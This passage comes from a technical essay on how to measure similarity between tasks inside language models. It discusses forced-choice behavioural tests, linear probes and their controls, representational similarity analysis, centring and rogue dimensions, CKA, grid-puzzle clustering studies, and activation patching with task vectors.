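Another kind of behavioural evidence is a model's own judgement of similarity. A researcher could ask the model how alike "state the antonym" and "state the comparative form" are, but its answer may reflect how people write about these tasks in its training text. If so, the answer would just repeat the human labels.

A more systematic approach is to collect a very large number of small choices. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations*, using 5,000 English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models. In the *forced-choice* test, a model was given one noun and 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to the first. Each noun went through 313 rounds, which compared it with every other noun exactly once. In the *free-association* test, the model produced five associated words for each noun, and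 did so 126 times. The researchers counted two nouns as similar if the model's responses to them were similar.

Schiekiera and colleagues compared this map of similarities with one built from the models' hidden states, the activations for each noun at each layer. The forced choices matched the hidden states substantially better than the free associations did. They also helped predict internal similarities for words left out of the fitting, beyond what standard word vectors or the other models could predict. The researchers attribute the advantage to the fixed set of candidates, which makes responses to different nouns overlap. Free associations draw on an open vocabulary, so two related nouns may have few responses in common.

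This study shows that a model's choices can carry information about how its activations for nouns are arranged. The result may not extend to tasks, because an instruction tells the model to do something, and two instructions with similar meanings could lead to quite different computations. One could run a similar test with instructions instead of nouns and check the choices against activations in the same way.

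Questions that ask a model how similar two tasks are would need careful wording. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the wording of a tool's description led models to report a task as less aversive. Explicitly telling the models to treat that wording as cosmetic and report only on outcomes didn't remove the effect in two of the four. These were reports of aversiveness, not similarity, but a model's judgement of similarity might also shift with the wording of the question.

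### Same answers, different workings

Even a perfect record of a model's behaviour would not show whether it uses the same internal process for different tasks. The same process with a different setting can produce different answers, and this may be partly true of comparatives and antonyms. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads were active in the early layers for both.

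Identical answers are also inconclusive, because different rules can give the same answer to a query. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits. One rule swaps the two halves of the string. Another reverses the string and then moves its first digit to the end. Both turn 10110101 into 01011011, so a model's answer to that query can't show which rule it is following. The query 10000000 distinguishes the two rules, because it becomes 00001000 under the first and 00000010 under the second. Breslow and colleagues calculated that after eight or more examples, there is at most a 1% chance that another rule in their set fits all the examples but gives a different answer to the next query.

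More queries can rule out other mappings, but they can't show which method computes the mapping. Moving the first digit to the end four times gives the same result as swapping the halves for all 256 possible strings, so a program's answers wouldn't show which method it used. Similarly, a language model might use different methods within a single task. It might retrieve "short" as the antonym of "tall" from a memorised pair, but produce "unhelpful" from "helpful" by adding a prefix. Both answers would be correct and have the same human label.

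## Separable representations: what a probe for the task shows

Since a model's answers can't show which method produced them, the next place to look is its activations. The simplest thing to check is whether a flat boundary can divide the activations for one task from those for another. Two sets of activations, $S_A$ and $S_B$, are *linearly separable* if there are weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a number $b$ such that

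$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b > 0 \ \text{ for every } \mathbf{x} \in S_A, \qquad \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b < 0 \ \text{ for every } \mathbf{x} \in S_B$$

The points where the sum is zero form a *hyperplane*, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Training a linear probe means looking for a hyperplane that puts as many activations as possible on the correct side.

### Over 98% accuracy

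Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran this test on their paraphrase sets. They had 200 wordings for each of eight tasks (the adjective pair, the animal pair and the four from BIG-bench), or 1,600 instructions in all. They recorded the activation at each instruction's final token, trained a linear probe on some of the activations, and tested it on others. The probe's accuracy was above 98% for every task, in both base and post-trained models. The model hasn't reached the query at that token, so the probe can't be relying on the answer.

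How impressive a score of 98% is depends on what the probe had to do. If it chose among all eight tasks, guessing would score 12.5%. If it separated one task from the other seven, answering "no" every time would score 87.5%, and a probe that scored 98% could still often confuse the two tasks in a pair. Comparatives make up an eighth of the paraphrases, so if every error were a comparative misclassified as an antonym, the probe would misclassify 16% of the comparatives. A probe trained only on the adjective pair would avoid this problem.

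The layer matters too, because the vectors at a final full stop start out identical, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't report which layer they probed.

### Overlapping clusters and distinct ones

The same study also plotted the activations using *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which looks for directions that maximise

$$J(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{S}_B \mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{S}_W \mathbf{w}}$$

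Here $\mathbf{S}_B$ describes how far apart the task averages are, and $\mathbf{S}_W$ describes how much each task's paraphrases spread around that task's average. In the resulting two-dimensional plots, the tasks formed well-defined clusters, but a straight line couldn't always separate them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues give comparatives and antonyms as their example of overlapping tasks.

The overlap is compatible with 98% accuracy because eight tasks can differ along up to seven LDA directions, and the plot shows only two. Tasks that overlap in the plot can be separate along the others. LDA is also fitted to all eight tasks together, so its directions may mostly reflect large differences, such as the one between spotting sarcasm and transforming an adjective. The overlap suggests that the two adjective tasks are closer together than most, but testing this requires a measure of distance.

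The plot in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) looks much cleaner. Instead of an instruction, they gave LLaMA 7B examples of a task, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query and another arrow. They called the activation at the last arrow the *task vector*. They made 50 of these for each task, using different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors for each task formed a distinct cluster.

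Their plotting method was *t-SNE*, which arranges points on a flat surface so that points close together in the original space stay close. It doesn't use the task labels, so its clusters are more convincing than those from LDA, which finds directions that separate the labelled groups. But t-SNE can bend and stretch the space, so the distances between clusters in the plot aren't reliable. Some of the separation may also come from the kind of words in the examples, because the tasks range from finding the next letter to naming a country's capital.

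Bigoulaeva and colleagues say their own plots partly contrast with this result. The contrast is hard to interpret because the plotting method, the model and the type of prompt all differ. A t-SNE plot of the 1,600 OLMo activations would be a fairer comparison.

### Points in 2,048 dimensions

It is surprisingly easy to separate points when each one consists of many numbers. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing $N$ points into two groups a hyperplane through the origin can achieve in $n$ dimensions. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives his formula as

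$$C(N, n) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

For three points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. For four points, it is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16. If there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every term of the binomial expansion, so the formula gives all $2^N$ labellings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that a hyperplane can produce half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions.

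*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that residual stream activations have 2,048 dimensions in the 1B model and 4,096 in the 7B model. Both exceed the number of paraphrases, 1,600, so if a researcher labeled each paraphrase by tossing a coin, some hyperplane would separate the heads from the tails perfectly. Setting $y_i$ to 1 for heads and −1 for tails gives one equation, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i = y_i$, for each paraphrase's activation $\mathbf{x}_i$. In the 1B model, that makes 1,600 equations with 2,048 unknown weights, which always have a solution if the activations are linearly independent.

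The formula requires the points to be in *general position*, which means that every subset of $n$ or fewer points is linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition and explains that if the points lie in a smaller subspace, the formula still applies with that subspace's dimension in place of $n$. Activations for paraphrases of a few instructions may well lie close to such a subspace. Coin-toss labels might then be harder to fit than the figure of 2,048 implies, but this would need to be checked before taking a perfect fit as evidence.

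A probe's accuracy on the paraphrases used to train it is therefore nearly worthless as evidence. Its accuracy on held-out paraphrases is informative, because labels assigned by coin toss have no pattern that could carry over to new paraphrases. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), on a task about whether a count was odd or even, probes trained on shuffled labels had average accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

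Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored their probe on test samples, so Cover's result doesn't explain their 98%. But 200 rewordings of a seven-word sentence probably include many near-copies, and if these appear in both the training and test sets, the test is easier than it looks. Keeping similar wordings in the same set would make it stricter, although the split would need care, since the researchers don't report the size of their training set.

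### The task or the word "antonym"

Held-out accuracy shows that some pattern carries over to new paraphrases, but that pattern might be the presence of a particular word. The paraphrase sets don't rule this out, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues didn't ask for wordings without "antonym" or "opposite" in the prompt they used to generate them. A probe that detected traces of these words would score very well even if the model did not yet represent the task.

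The similar results for base and post-trained models fit this explanation, since any decent language model keeps track of recent words. They also fit the more interesting explanation that models learn to represent tasks before post-training. The probe could also be relying on punctuation. The original instruction for the sarcasm task ends in a colon and the other seven end in a full stop, so if the paraphrases kept this difference, the final token alone would identify the sarcasm task.

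A *bag-of-words* baseline would be easy to run. It is the same kind of classifier, trained only on how many times each word appears in an instruction. For the adjective pair, a rule based on four or five words would probably sort nearly all the paraphrases correctly. If the baseline also scored 98%, the probe's result would be no evidence that the model had turned the words into anything more abstract.

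Paraphrases without the key words would be a better test. One could train the probe on ordinary wordings and test it on "Name the quality something has if it isn't like this at all" and "Which form of this word fits something with more of the quality?" If the probe still worked, the activations would have to share something about what the instructions mean. Such paraphrases are hard to write in quantity and may sound odd, so the probe could fail because the model hadn't understood them.

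Another option is to put both key words in every instruction:

- "Given an adjective, state its antonym, not its comparative form."
- "Given an adjective, state its comparative form, not its antonym."

These prompts contain exactly the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier can do no better than chance. The word order differs, however, so a probe could still tell them apart by detecting the most recent key word. Adding versions that start with the unwanted task ("Don't state its comparative form; state its antonym") would fix this.

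It would also be useful to train a probe within a single task, for example to distinguish antonym paraphrases that contain "antonym" from those that contain "opposite". The probe would probably do well, though few people would call these two different tasks. If it did as well as the probe for antonyms and comparatives, then high accuracy couldn't be what separates one task from another.

### Control labels

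A more general check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. One of their tests was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. They intended this to be something that only the probe itself could learn, and defined a probe's *selectivity* as

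$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is an argument for keeping the probe simple.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a probe trained on instructions has picked up the task, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property in question. Suppose a researcher labelled each of the 400 adjective paraphrases at random. Accuracy on held-out paraphrases would be about 50%, so a probe with 98% accuracy on the real labels would have a selectivity of 48 points, whether it had picked up the task or the word "antonym".

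The control labels need to track whatever the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation will succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

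For the adjectives, the researcher could give each key word a random label. Instructions with "antonym" or "more" might get a 1, and those with "opposite" or "comparative" a 0. Each task would then have instructions with both labels, so a probe that learned the labels would have to be using vocabulary. If it did about as well as the task probe, the activations would contain enough information about vocabulary to explain the original result.

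*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to Hewitt and Liang's method. Its own method, which uses prompting to get the labels, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By the usual reading, the method was unselective, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper's explanation is that a representation can contain information about labels even when they are random, because an activation that identifies a word also helps predict any label attached to that word. This is a flaw if the control is supposed to measure only what the probe can learn by itself, but it is useful in a test for vocabulary, where the researcher wants to know how well the activations identify words.

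Accuracy also reveals little about how distinctions differ when every score is close to 100%. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without the activations, the labels for 200 antonym and 200 comparative paraphrases take 400 bits. They take far fewer if a probe can learn the distinction from a few examples, so this measure could show a difference between two distinctions that probes both identify with 98% accuracy.

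### Separable but almost in the same place

Suppose the controls all work out and the probe really does detect the task. The two tasks could still lie much closer together than two wordings of one task. Here are some invented activations with two numbers each, for three styles of paraphrase:

| Style | Antonym | Comparative |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | (−10, 0.01) | (−10, −0.01) |
| Neutral | (0, 0.01) | (0, −0.01) |
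| Ornate | (10, 0.01) | (10, −0.01) |

A probe with weights 0 and 1 ignores style and classifies every paraphrase correctly. The averages for the two tasks are 0.02 apart, while two wordings of the same task are on average 13.3 apart, more than 600 times as far. On a plot, the six activations would look like three dots because activations for different tasks in the same style would nearly overlap.

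A real probe might miss such a small difference. A logistic regression would need a weight of about 460 on the second number to give the antonym paraphrases a probability of 99%, but researchers often penalise large weights to stop a probe from fitting noise. High accuracy is therefore some evidence that the difference isn't tiny, but the strength of that evidence depends on the penalty and on whether the researcher rescaled the activations first.

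Even if a probe can tell two tasks apart, the model may not use the difference. A probe could probably distinguish polite instructions from blunt ones, but that difference might not affect whether the model answers "short" or "taller". Testing whether it does requires activation patching or a similar intervention. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a base model can build the same representations of instructions as a post-trained one, but that only post-training enables those representations to select the circuits that process the query. If they are right, a probe can decode the task equally well from two models that use that information differently.

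## Distance between representations as a measure of task similarity

High probe accuracy shows that the activations for two tasks differ, but not by how much. A researcher who wants to know how similar antonyms and comparatives are inside a model has to measure the distance between their activations. A single distance means little, so the researcher also needs the distances between other tasks and between two wordings of the same task for comparison.

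### Building a task-similarity matrix

A *task-similarity matrix* is a table with one row and one column per task, where each cell gives the similarity between the activations for two tasks. The eight tasks used by Bigoulaeva and colleagues would give 28 different pairs.

The researcher first picks a layer and a token position to use for every task. The final instruction token is a good choice when the tasks are given as instructions, but some other positions are nearly useless. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examined tokens at which a few numbers in the activation become extremely large from a certain layer onwards. After that layer, the activation at such a token points in almost the same direction whatever the task or input, so every pair of tasks would look alike there.

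The next step is to average over a paraphrase set, which evens out the quirks of single wordings. If $\mathbf{x}_{t,p}$ is the activation for wording $p$ of task $t$, and each task has $P$ wordings, the average for the task is

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_t = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{x}_{t,p}$$

The researcher then subtracts the mean over all $T$ tasks, which is known as *centring*, and takes the cosine of what remains:

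$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_t, \qquad \text{sim}(s,t) = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_s - \mathbf{m},\ \bar{\mathbf{x}}_t - \mathbf{m})$$

These *centred cosines* fill the matrix. Subtracting one from 1 turns it into a distance.

Finally, the researcher compares the matrix of distances with another matrix, such as one based on human labels, with a 1 wherever two tasks share a label and a 0 everywhere else. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the entries of the two matrices across pairs of tasks. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the matrix of distances captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Because RSA compares only the matrices, it can relate sources that otherwise have little in common. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how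 Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Schiekiera and colleagues used it to compare models' choices between nouns with their hidden states.

Each task appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a test of whether an RSA correlation could be due to chance has to account for this. The usual solution is to shuffle the task names in one matrix thousands of times and count how often the shuffled matrix correlates with the other matrix at least as strongly as the original did.

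### Distance between tasks and distance between wordings

The matrix contains only averages, so it doesn't show how widely the wordings of each task are spread. A ratio of distances does:

$$R(s,t) = \frac{\text{mean}_{p,q}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_{s,p} - \mathbf{x}_{t,q}\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}(W_s + W_t)}, \qquad W_t = \text{mean}_{p \neq q}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_{t,p} - \mathbf{x}_{t,q}\rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 means that changing the task moves the activation as far, on average, as rewording the instruction does. The invented terse, neutral and ornate paraphrases from the previous section have a ratio of about 0.67, even though a probe could classify all of them correctly. The ratio is below 1 because each wording's activation is close to that of a wording for the other task.

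In a real model, the ratio can be close to 1 even for tasks that are clearly distinct. Suppose that activations have 2,048 dimensions, and that rewording an instruction varies each coordinate independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two wordings of the same task are then typically $\sqrt{2 \times 2048} = 64$ apart. If the averages for two tasks are 10 apart, a probe could tell the tasks apart with practically no mistakes, because the gap is ten times the standard deviation in that direction. But two wordings from different tasks are typically $\sqrt{4096 + 100} \approx 64.8$ apart, so the ratio is only about 1.01.

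Comparing averages makes the difference much clearer. If the researcher splits each task's 200 wordings into two halves and averages each half, the two averages for one task are about 6.4 apart, while averages from different tasks are about 11.9 apart, so the ratio rises to about 1.9. A ratio near 1 for single wordings therefore doesn't show that two tasks are the same for the model.

### Why subtract the mean

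Here are the cosines for three tasks with invented average activations A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 0, 1) and C = (10, −1, 0):

| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | −0.32 |
| A and C | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| B and C | 0.99 | −0.32 |

Nearly all of the similarity in the raw cosines comes from the first number, which is 10 in every case and so carries no information about the task. Someone who looked only at those cosines would probably conclude that the model hardly distinguishes the tasks. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0, 1/3), leaves (0, 1, −1/3), (0, 0, 2/3) and (0, −1, −1/3), and A and C now point in largely opposite directions.

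Brain data has the same problem. *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* gives the example of an experiment in which a cue precedes every picture. The response to the cue adds a shared pattern to every measurement, which makes all the correlations highly positive. Instructions also share at least some features, since they are all English sentences and most end in a full stop.

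In language models, a handful of dimensions can account for most of the shared part. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine of two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ into the contributions of single dimensions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine between random pairs of tokens in four models of the time, each with 768 dimensions. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In its final layer, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the mean for the others was about −0.08. They call such dimensions *rogue dimensions*.

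Centring solves the problem only if a rogue dimension stays nearly constant, as the first number does in A, B and C. If it varies a lot, it can still dominate the cosines after centring. To see how much the variation mattered, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and recalculated every cosine. In layer 11 of another model, BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones.

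They recommend *standardisation*, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. They also found that rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. If that holds for newer models, it complicates comparisons at an instruction's final full stop, because the full stop's position changes with the length of the paraphrase.

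Extreme values are still common. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe them as pervasive and trace how they arise in six models from four families. But their size varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and in OLMo-1124-7B, which is from the family that Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied. How misleading raw cosines are therefore depends on the model and on whether the chosen token has these extreme values.

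Centring makes the similarity of two tasks depend on which other tasks are in the set. Adding a fourth task, D = (10, 0, −9), to the example moves the mean to (10, 0, −2). The centred cosine of A and B rises from −0.32 to 0.89, and that of A and C from −0.80 to 0.60, although none of the three has changed. With only two tasks, the mean lies halfway between them and the centred cosine is always −1, so a researcher can't use it to compare antonyms and comparatives without including other tasks.

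*The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* argues that correlations between centred brain patterns should not be interpreted as similarity, and recommends working with the original data in most cases. It allows exceptions, such as when all the conditions vary together extremely strongly, and activations with large shared components seem to be one. Straight-line distances avoid the problem, because subtracting the same vector from two activations doesn't change the distance between them. A and B are 1.41 apart and A and C are 2 apart, whether or not D is included. However, Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions affect straight-line distances too.

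### Grid puzzles grouped by layout, then by action

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used centred cosines to compare several human labellings of the same 1,600 tasks. Each task is a puzzle with coloured grids. The model sees three input grids with their matching output grids, and has to work out the rule from these examples alone and apply it to a new grid.

A program generated each puzzle by combining a *layout* (the arrangement of the input grid), a *selector* (which objects change) and an *action* (what happens to them, such as recolouring or removal). Each puzzle also belongs to one of 16 *concepts*, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with 100 puzzles per concept. One "inside and outside" puzzle might involve recolouring lines inside a container, and another removing coloured cells between two lines. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts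 identified the right one for 96.75% of the puzzles, so the concepts are easy enough for a person to recognise.

Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activation at the closing bracket of the third output grid, where the model has just seen all three examples. For each puzzle, they did this with eight *support sets*, each containing different examples of the same rule, and averaged the results. The support sets serve as a paraphrase set because they vary the examples while keeping the task the same. They then subtracted the mean over all puzzles at each layer and computed cosine distances.

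To test a labelling, they took a puzzle $i$, a puzzle $j$ with the same label and a puzzle $k$ with a different one, and checked which was closer to $i$. The score is the probability

$$\Pr\left[d(i,j) < d(i,k)\right]$$

averaged over puzzles and then over labels. Chance is 50%.

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight reasoning model, representations of puzzles with the same layout were the most reliably close. The score for layout then fell, while the score for action rose from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39. Action was still ahead in the final layer, at 70.5%. The table gives the scores at layer 39, along with those for VARC, a much smaller model that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on the puzzles.

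| Labelling | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Three other models showed a similar shift from layout to action. Action peaked at 68.4% in Gemma4-31B, 67.9% in GPT-OSS-120B and 69.7% in Qwen3.5-9B.

In Qwen3.5-27B, action scored higher than concept at every layer. So the concept labels, which give the benchmark its name and are easy for a person to recognise, describe the model's grouping less well than the action labels do. But the action labels are human labels too, which the researchers wrote into the puzzle generator. Even the best of the four labellings gets the order wrong in more than a quarter of comparisons, so some other grouping might fit better. The scores may also favour labellings with narrow categories, whose members have more in common.

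The shift is also weaker for puzzles whose concept is an operation, such as "copy", than for those whose concept is a position or relation, such as "above and below". Each kind makes up half of the concepts. Qwen3.5-27B's score for action peaked at about 76% on the position and relation concepts but only about 66% on the operation concepts, where all four labellings scored around 60% by the final layer. In Gemma4-31B, layout was ahead again on the operation concepts by the final layer.

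Puzzles with the same action might simply look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues controlled for visual similarity. They described each example with 30 features, including grid size, the proportion of each colour and the number of cells that change. They then repeated the comparison using only pairs of puzzles with the same type of layout and similar features. They also balanced how often each action appeared.

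Under the strictest version of this control, the peak score for action fell by only 1.8 points, to 71.6%. Scores fell substantially in the early and late layers, so visual similarity probably explains more of the grouping there. The same test on a larger set of 132 visual features, without a language model, gave a score of just under 60%. These controls make a purely visual explanation of the peak unlikely, although a set of features can't capture every way two grids look alike.

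VARC instead represents each puzzle with a single vector, which it learns during training and uses whenever it solves that puzzle. With the strictest visual matching, its score for action was practically unchanged, at 86.4%. VARC solved only 17.6% of the test grids, so grouping puzzles by action doesn't guarantee that a model can solve them. Mondorf and colleagues say that the link between the grouping and the models' behaviour is only correlational, and suggest moving an activation towards a cluster to see whether the model's answer changes.

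### Thirteen questions about the same video

The puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale* differ in their grids as well as their rules. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) came closer to the contrastive design by giving a model the same video clips with 13 different instructions, including "Caption the video in a short sentence" and "What is unusual about this video?" They mainly aimed to predict the brain activity of people watching films, but they also used RSA to test whether instructions with similar meanings produced similar states in the model.

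They measured the similarity of the instructions with two text-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that similar meanings get similar vectors. The two largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers then compared these similarities with those between the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes video and text. They used both its pretrained version and its instruction-tuned version. Thirteen instructions give 78 pairs, and the correlations over these pairs were as follows:

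| Version | Layer 5 | Layer 14 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.777 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.077 | 0.130 | 0.143 |

At layer 25, the similarity of the instructions accounted for about 60% of the variance in the pretrained model's similarities, but only about 2% in the tuned model's. The tuned model's highest correlation was 0.183, at layer 28, and none of its 29 layers had a significant correlation after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A weak relationship is still possible, because even if the 78 pairs were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.22 to be significant in a single test.

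Oota and colleagues suggest that the tuned model's states reflect what each task requires more than how its instruction is worded. Their evidence that the states reflect task requirements at all is much weaker than their evidence for the comparison with wording. They grouped the instructions by function, such as perception or reasoning, and compared the groups with clusters of the model's states using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a chance-level match. The functional groups scored −0.003, 0.010 and 0.042 at the three layers, while groups based on the instructions' text scored −0.132 at each. The functional groups matched the clusters poorly, and scored higher mainly because the text groups did worse than chance.

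The model's answers might explain some of the difference. Oota and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens that the model generated, so the states carry information about what it was writing. "Caption the video in a short sentence" and "Can you describe the video content in detail?" are similar in meaning, but in a sample, the tuned model answered the first with one sentence and the second with a paragraph. A model that follows instructions about length could have very different states for these two requests even if it represented them as nearly the same task. Each task also had only one wording, so we can't tell from the study how far a paraphrase would have moved the states.

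These results are compatible with the probe's similar accuracy in the base and post-trained OLMo models. Post-training could rearrange the activations for different tasks while leaving them just as easy to separate.

### Layer, position and metric

Mondorf and colleagues used the same puzzles, token position and metric throughout, but the best labelling still changed from layer to layer. For the adjective instructions, the distance at the final full stop starts at zero. The measured distance between two tasks therefore depends on the layer. Researchers can report all the layers or choose one in advance. If they look for the layer that best fits their labels, they need to correct for having tried several.

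The distance also depends on the token position where the representations are taken. At the end of an instruction it mostly reflects the request and its wording, while at the end of the prompt or over generated tokens it also reflects the answer.

Which tasks are closest can depend on the metric, even among simple metrics. If three tasks have representations P = (1, 0), Q = (3, 0) and R = (1, 1), then P is closer to Q by cosine, because they point in the same direction, but closer to R by straight-line distance. Cosine is the safer choice if the length of an activation is unrelated to the task, but it would miss a difference that the model encodes as length.

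*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is for comparing two whole sets of activations that come from the same prompts. Let $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ each have one row per prompt, with the mean of every column subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{Y}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X} \rVert_F\, \lVert \mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{Y} \rVert_F}$$

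where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set doesn't change it. CKA is the right tool for asking whether the 1B and 7B OLMo models arrange the same instructions in a similar way, since a researcher can't take the cosine of a vector with 2,048 numbers and one with 4,096.

CKA is the wrong tool for measuring how far apart two tasks are. Suppose $\mathbf{X}$ holds the activations for 200 adjectives under the antonym instruction, and $\mathbf{Y}$ holds those for the same adjectives under the comparative instruction. If changing the instruction shifted every activation by the same vector, subtracting the column means would remove the shift, and CKA would be exactly 1 however large the shift was.

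The number of groups in a matrix is also partly a matter of choice. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026), a study of compressed models, clustered 22 tasks by how active each attention head was relative to its average over all the tasks. The standard measure of cluster quality clearly favoured two groups, formal tasks and the rest, but the study reports five because that was the finest division that stayed stable across nine models. Some groupings differed from what the task names might suggest. Language identification, for example, was grouped with the formal tasks in seven of the nine models. A test of common sense had no stable group, with seven different sets of partners across the models.

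Tasks can also look related because their prompts are similar. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) checked for this after grouping 46 tasks by the neurons they shared. It compared the grouping with four measures of prompt similarity, and used a regression over all 1,035 pairs of tasks to test whether shared neurons carried information beyond the wording. It concludes that prompt similarity doesn't drive the grouping. A regression like this would also be useful for a matrix of instructions, where tasks with similar names often have similar wordings.

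Even a distance that is consistent across layers and metrics may have little connection to the model's behavior. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions. Two tasks could therefore be far apart along dimensions that barely affect whether the model answers "taller" or "short".

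## Vectors that carry a task from one prompt to another

Researchers can test which differences a model uses by moving activations from one prompt to another and seeing how the answers change. This is more direct than measuring distance, which can't show whether the model uses a difference. Two tasks are *causally similar* to the extent that the model's internal state for one can replace its state for the other without changing the answers.

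Here is one way to score this. As before, $B(x)$ is the set of acceptable answers to the query $x$ under instruction $i_B$. Let $M(i_B, x; z_A)$ be the model's answer when a researcher takes the state $z_A$ from a prompt for task A and copies it into a prompt for task B. Then

$$\text{sub}(A \to B) = \frac{\text{share of queries with } M(i_B, x; z_A) \in B(x)}{\text{share of queries with } M(i_B, x; z_{B'}) \in B(x)}$$

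where $z_{B'}$ comes from a different wording of B's own instruction. Dividing by the second share allows for the damage that any copying might do. A score near 1 means that the two states are interchangeable at the chosen layer and position, and a score near 0 means that the copied state nearly always spoils the answer. The queries have to be ones on which the tasks disagree, because with Japan as the query, the states for "capital city" and "largest city" would both lead to "Tokyo". The score can also differ by direction.

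Two activations can be causally interchangeable even when they are much farther apart than two that lead to different answers. In the invented paraphrase example from earlier, the terse and ornate antonym activations were (−10, 0.01) and (10, 0.01), and the terse comparative activation was (−10, −0.01). If the later layers use only the sign of the second number, the two antonym activations are interchangeable although they are 20 apart, while the terse antonym and comparative activations lead to different answers although they are only 0.02 apart.

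### Task vectors and function vectors

The idea that a single vector can carry a task comes largely from research on *in-context learning*, in which a prompt demonstrates a task with examples instead of describing it. Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model handles such a prompt in two stages:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ is the set of examples and $x$ is the query. The first stage, $\mathcal{A}$, compresses the examples into a task vector, and the second, $f$, applies that vector to the query.

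To test this, they took the task vector from a prompt with examples and a dummy query, then used it to overwrite the activation at the arrow in a second prompt, which contained only the real query and the arrow. Information about the examples could therefore come only from the vector. Across seven models and 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples in view, while the second prompt without the vector reached only 10–20%.

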